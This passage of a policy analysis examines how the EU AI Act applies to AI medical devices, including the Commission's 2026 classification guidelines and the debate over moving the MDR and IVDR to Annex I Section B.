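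The association's request named no latest date, so the duties might never have started if one standard had stalled. MedTech Europe could answer that the MDR and IVDR would protect patients in the meantime, which is true for most physical risks but less true for risks specific to AI. The legislators kept 2 August 2028, a year earlier than the association had asked for in 2025.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

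The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. It drew on the 2025 consultation, comments from member states and workshops in December 2025.

The draft offers manufacturers nothing new on medium-risk devices. The European Commission wrote that the AI Act "builds on the sectoral risk classification of regulated products", so a manufacturer that thinks its class IIa program is too harmless for the high-risk category has to seek a change to Rule 11. The Commission also wrote that Article 6(1) should spare low-risk products unnecessary burdens, but because of Rule 11, very little medical software benefits.

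The Commission left room for more detailed guidance on particular sectors, which could give MedTech Europe some of the explanations it has asked for.

The draft may also classify some medical AI as high-risk through biometric categorisation, one of the uses listed in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) cites the Commission's example of a system that records how patients walk and sorts them into early or advanced stages of a disease. Heart and brain signals also count as biometric data. The law firm reads the draft as giving no research exemption to tools that sort study participants in this way. Manufacturers who want studies exempted will not like that, although the firm is describing tools for running research as well as devices under test.

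### Third-party assessment and class I software

Section 2.3 of the draft covers the second condition of Article 6(1), third-party conformity assessment. Much EU product law offers standard assessment procedures called modules. In module A, the manufacturer checks the product alone. Some laws, including those on toys and machinery, allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards, and otherwise require a notified body.

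The European Commission says that the AI in such a product is high-risk whichever procedure the manufacturer picks. Otherwise, a toy company could take its AI out of the high-risk category by choosing to follow a standard. The classification depends on whether the law subjects the product to extra scrutiny, and the Commission counts self-assessment with mandatory standards as such scrutiny.

Device manufacturers rarely have this choice, because the device's class determines whether they need a notified body. The MDR lets makers of ordinary class I software certify it themselves, whether or not they apply harmonised standards. The Commission's reasoning about toys therefore does not apply to class I software, which stays outside Article 6(1), as in the MDCG's table.

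Osborne Clarke seems to read the draft differently. It writes that self-certification of class I software "cannot be used to argue out of high-risk AI status", because the MDR and IVDR neither provide for module A nor make standards mandatory for self-declaration. But the Commission equates self-assessment with third-party assessment only where standards are mandatory, so the absence of mandatory standards suggests that class I software is not high-risk. The MDCG's plain "No" for class I is the better reading, though the final guidelines could usefully confirm it.

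The consultation on the draft guidelines was due to close on 23 June 2026, but the Commission extended it to 23 July. It planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance software company Secure Privacy. In early December 2026, there was no sign that it had done so.

It is also unclear whether MedTech Europe commented on the draft. Its newsletter, *MedTech Monthly July 2026* (2026), reports responses to consultations on health data and on data protection in research but mentions none on high-risk classification. The consultation on the draft was still open when the newsletter came out, so the association may have responded later.

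## Should device law carry the AI requirements instead of the AI Act?

MedTech Europe would prefer that the EU move the MDR and IVDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. An AI device that needs a notified body would still be classified as high-risk, but AI-specific requirements would have to come from device law.

### Section A, Section B and Article 2(2)

Annex I lists product laws in two sections, which Article 6(1) treats alike. Section A covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in these products. Section B covers civil aviation, cars, motorcycles, tractors, ships' equipment and railways.

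Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the Act. In the wording adopted in 2024, high-risk AI systems in these products are subject only to Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109, and Article 112, which requires the Commission to review the Act periodically. Article 57, on supervised test environments, also applies once the product's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Articles 8 to 15, which include the requirements on training data, logging and human oversight, do not apply, and neither do the duties of manufacturers and hospitals in the articles that follow.

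Articles 102 to 109 amend the transport laws so that the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under those laws. This is a weaker duty than having to copy the articles, because the Commission can adapt a requirement to aircraft or trains. The Act also sets no date by which the Commission must write any rules.

For the program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans, a move to Section B would work like this:

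1. The program would still be in class III and need a notified body, so Article 6(1) would still make it high-risk.
2. Article 2(2) would stop Articles 8 to 15 from applying to it.
3. The manufacturer would still have to meet the MDR, including its rules on risk management and clinical evidence, and the notified body would still check.
4. If the Commission added AI requirements to the MDR, the manufacturer would have to meet those too, and the notified body would check them in the same assessment.

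Until the Commission acted, the high-risk label would have almost no practical effect.

The move could also have the odd result that a class I chatbot has a transparency duty that a class IIa chatbot lacks. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI and to mark AI-generated content. Read literally, Article 2(2) would remove these duties too, but only for systems that Article 6(1) makes high-risk, which excludes class I software. In March 2026 MedTech Europe complained that it was uncertain whether the marking rule covers devices. The move would settle that question for most devices, but not for class I software.

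Emergency triage software is a harder case because it can be high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Annex III, while Article 2(2) refers only to Article 6(1). Excluding AI devices from Annex III, as Bitkom requests, would resolve this by leaving Article 6(1) as their only route to high-risk status.

### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

The move is part of COM(2025) 1023, a proposal the European Commission published on 16 December 2025, which also contains the new Rule 11. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an earlier evaluation found that the current device rules cause unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients. Most of the proposal is about device law itself. For instance, it would replace five-year certificates with open-ended ones that notified bodies review periodically, and give the European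 Medicines Agency a larger supporting role.

Article 4 of the proposal would put the MDR and IVDR in Section B. Other provisions would let the Commission set AI requirements for devices through delegated and implementing acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself under an existing law. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, and a committee of member states oversees implementing acts. The proposal sets no deadline for using these powers on AI.

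The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, according to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), the key features of the existing legislation would stay the same. That is a fair description of the changes to certificates but a poor one of the AI provisions, which would stop most of the AI Act from applying to the entire medical device industry.

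### Would devices stay "fully subject" to the requirements?

If AI devices moved to Section B, the AI Act's requirements would stop applying to them directly under Article 2(2). The requirements would apply again only to the extent that the Commission wrote them into the MDR and IVDR. MedTech Europe wrote in March 2026 that the devices "would still remain fully subject to the AI Act's requirements" through device law, but that would not be true on the day of the move.

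By May, MedTech Europe was more careful, writing that the requirements "are to be reflected" in device law and that this "does not amount to deregulation". It also proposed an amendment obliging the Commission to adopt a delegated act with the AI requirements within 12 months of the revision's entry into force, a deadline that would be unnecessary if the requirements still applied.

The amendment would bring the law much closer to what the association described in March, but would not match it fully. It covers the "relevant" requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, so the Commission would have to decide which ones are relevant. These would go in Annex I of each device regulation, which sets out what a device must achieve. That annex suits rules on training data, but not the duties of hospitals. The amendment would not replace the duties hospitals have under Article 26 of the Act. A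 hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the right competence and training, and must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The timing is also a problem. The delegated act would be due a year after the revised device law enters into force, so that law would have to be in force by 2 August 2027 for the delegated act to be due by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's direct duties start. Parliament does not expect to vote on its position until early 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. If the revision entered into force on 1 March 2028 and the move took effect at once, the delegated act would not be due until 1 March 2029. For about seven months after August 2028, devices would be subject to neither the AI Act's requirements nor their replacements. The gap would be longer if manufacturers got time to adapt, or if the Commission was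 late, as it was with its classification guidelines. Legislators could avoid the gap by delaying the move until the delegated act applies, but MedTech Europe's amendment does not do that.

*The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026) argues the opposite. In this joint letter of 15 July, the European consumer organisation BEUC and groups representing doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and digital rights campaigners wrote that the proposal "strips" AI devices of core safeguards and would leave patients "unprotected" against the risks that the Act addresses.

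"Strips" is close to what Article 2(2) does, but the duties have not started yet, so patients would lose a future protection. "Unprotected" goes too far, because a notified body can object under the MDR if a program misses melanomas on dark skin and so performs badly for some of its intended patients. But unlike Article 10 of the AI Act, device law does not explicitly require the manufacturer to examine its training data for this kind of bias.

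BEUC and its co-signatories also predict that the Commission would "inevitably" water down some requirements when rewriting them for devices. The Commission's text would allow this, but whether it happens depends on rules that nobody has drafted.

| | Section A (current law) | Section B, before new AI rules for devices | Section B, with MedTech Europe's amendment carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under Article 6(1)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
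| Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Do not apply | "Relevant" requirements apply through device law |
| Hospitals' duties under Article 26 | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Existing MDR and IVDR requirements | Apply | Apply | Apply |

BEUC's description is therefore more accurate than MedTech Europe's under the Commission's own text. With the amendment, MedTech Europe would be mostly right about the product requirements, after a delay.

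### The Digital Omnibus on AI and the new dates

The Commission had sent Parliament and the Council the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, one month before the device revision. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but kept devices in Section A, directly under the Act, while the device revision took them out of that section.

In March 2026, MedTech Europe asked legislators to use the Omnibus, the faster of the two proposals, to move devices to Section B. That month, MEPs voted to delay and simplify the Act's rules for medical devices (Underwood, 2026). Parliament and Council negotiators met on 28 April without agreeing, then reached a deal in talks on 6 and 7 May.

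The deal, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left devices in Section A, so the AI Act's requirements will still apply to them directly. It postponed manufacturers' duties by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The result disappointed MedTech Europe, which then focused on the device revision. It had prepared for this with a paper on the revision that included the amendment on delegated acts and was dated 5 May, just before the final talks on the Omnibus.

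BEUC and its co-signatories object that the proposal would reopen a question legislators had only just settled, creating the uncertainty it is meant to remove. Their concern about uncertainty is reasonable. But the Commission had made its device proposal almost five months before the Omnibus deal, and the legislators did not withdraw it or vote it down. It is at least as plausible that they kept devices in Section A for now and left the longer-term question to the device revision.

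### The case for the move

MedTech Europe mainly argues that device law and the AI Act overlap, and that a single set of rules would be easier to follow and would get new products to patients sooner. It also expects a single conformity assessment, but the Act already provides for one. The joint letter lists other duplicate requirements that legislators have removed: manufacturers need only one EU declaration of conformity and can report serious incidents through the existing device system.

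The stronger argument for moving medical devices to Section B is that the Act still keeps some of its rules and procedures separate from device law. The move would end the dispute over "substantial modification", because only the device terms would decide which software updates need a new assessment. Notified bodies could assess devices without a separate designation under the AI Act, and guidance would come from people who know devices. None of these benefits depends on weakening a requirement.

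Moving the requirements into the MDR and IVDR would also create new work, because the EU would probably have to recognise the AI standards now in preparation a second time, under device law, or ask for different ones. This could be a nuisance for an industry that already complains about late standards.

MedTech Europe says Section B has "already proven successful" elsewhere and gives aviation as its example. The EU Aviation Safety Agency builds AI requirements into its existing system for certifying aircraft, without a separate AI regime. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but not that it works better, because the Act's high-risk duties have not started for any product and there is nothing to compare it with. Aviation also has one EU agency that develops the rules and certifies aircraft designs, whereas devices depend on many notified bodies and national authorities.

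The association adds that the move would let the same authorities handle every incident involving a device. Otherwise, a hospital might have to report a faulty scanner to one authority and the AI inside it to another. BEUC and its co-signatories reply that the device authorities stay in charge under the AI Act too. They do by default, but member states can appoint a different authority, so MedTech Europe's worry is legitimate but not a strong reason to move all devices.

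Bitkom and BVMed, the German medical technology association, also support the move. All three associations represent companies that would save money and time if the AI requirements were lighter or came later. But MedTech Europe's request for a deadline counts in its favour, because an association that only wanted to escape the requirements would have had no reason to ask the Commission to hurry.

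### The case against

Before the Omnibus deal, CPME, which represents doctors, and HOPE, the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation, argued in their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) that device law was not written for software that learns from data. They said the AI Act fills the gap by addressing bias, unrepresentative data and performance that declines over time. The MDCG's guidance largely supports their view that device law has this gap.

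CPME and HOPE also argued that the Act sets out what notified bodies should check, such as the quality of datasets, the design of human oversight and the plan for monitoring performance. They fear that without it, the quality of an assessment would depend on which notified body carried it out. This is a good argument against the Commission's text, which leaves the AI requirements for later. It is weaker against a version with a complete delegated act, because notified bodies would then have a common list again.

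Other parts of the letter are weaker. The two groups say the Act was designed for new developments such as communication between machines and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But the Act's high-risk chapter has no rules specific to agents, and a device regulation could deal with them equally well. The groups also expect hospitals to remain slow to adopt AI without proper certification. That is plausible, but they give no evidence that doctors care which law a certificate comes from.

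Doctors have an interest in the outcome because they worry about liability. CPME and HOPE point out that automatic logs can matter in disputes over fault. Clear duties for manufacturers also make it easier for a doctor to show that the software was to blame. Hospitals, by contrast, would partly benefit from a move to Section B, because it would free them from Article 26. HOPE opposes the move anyway, which makes its position more convincing. The German Medical Association also opposes it.

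So is TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. Its press release for a September meeting of EU health ministers, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), warned of a "Sektor-Exit", the departure of a whole industry from the AI Act under cover of the device reform. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from testing devices, so they have a commercial interest in more testing. That interest bears most directly on the association's other complaint, that the reform would reduce independent checks. Its interest in the AI Act question is less clear-cut, because the same notified bodies would test AI devices under either section. They would lose work only if the requirements became lighter, which would also give patients reason to worry.

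### The committee vote of 3 December 2026

Parliament's public health committee leads on the device revision. Its rapporteur, the member who steers the bill through, is the German centre-right MEP Oliver Schenk. The internal market committee gives a non-binding opinion, and its draft rejected the move to Section B, according to BEUC and its co-signatories. They asked legislators to delete Article 4 and the related provisions on AI.

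The health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with certain changes. In a statement on the vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients and said the committee had missed a chance to improve their safety. Both reports suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. Neither establishes whether it also set a deadline for the AI requirements, which MedTech Europe had asked for and which matters almost as much to patients as the move itself.

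The Council seemed fairly open to the idea in June. According to the Council of the European Union, several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, and some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. But governments also questioned several of the Commission's other new powers to amend definitions, annexes and requirements by delegated act, and the Council's lawyers were examining them. This could matter for AI because, without a delegated act or something similar, there is no way to put the AI requirements back into device law.

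The full Parliament is due to vote next, in early 2027. The Council must also adopt a position before the two can negotiate a final text. Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* reports that health ministers passed the file to the Irish presidency of the Council in June, and that the presidency promised to move quickly. Lithuania takes over the presidency in January 2027.

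Devices stay in Section A until a new law is in force. A manufacturer that wants to be ready by 2 August 2028 therefore has to prepare for requirements that the EU may withdraw shortly before they apply and then bring back in a different form.
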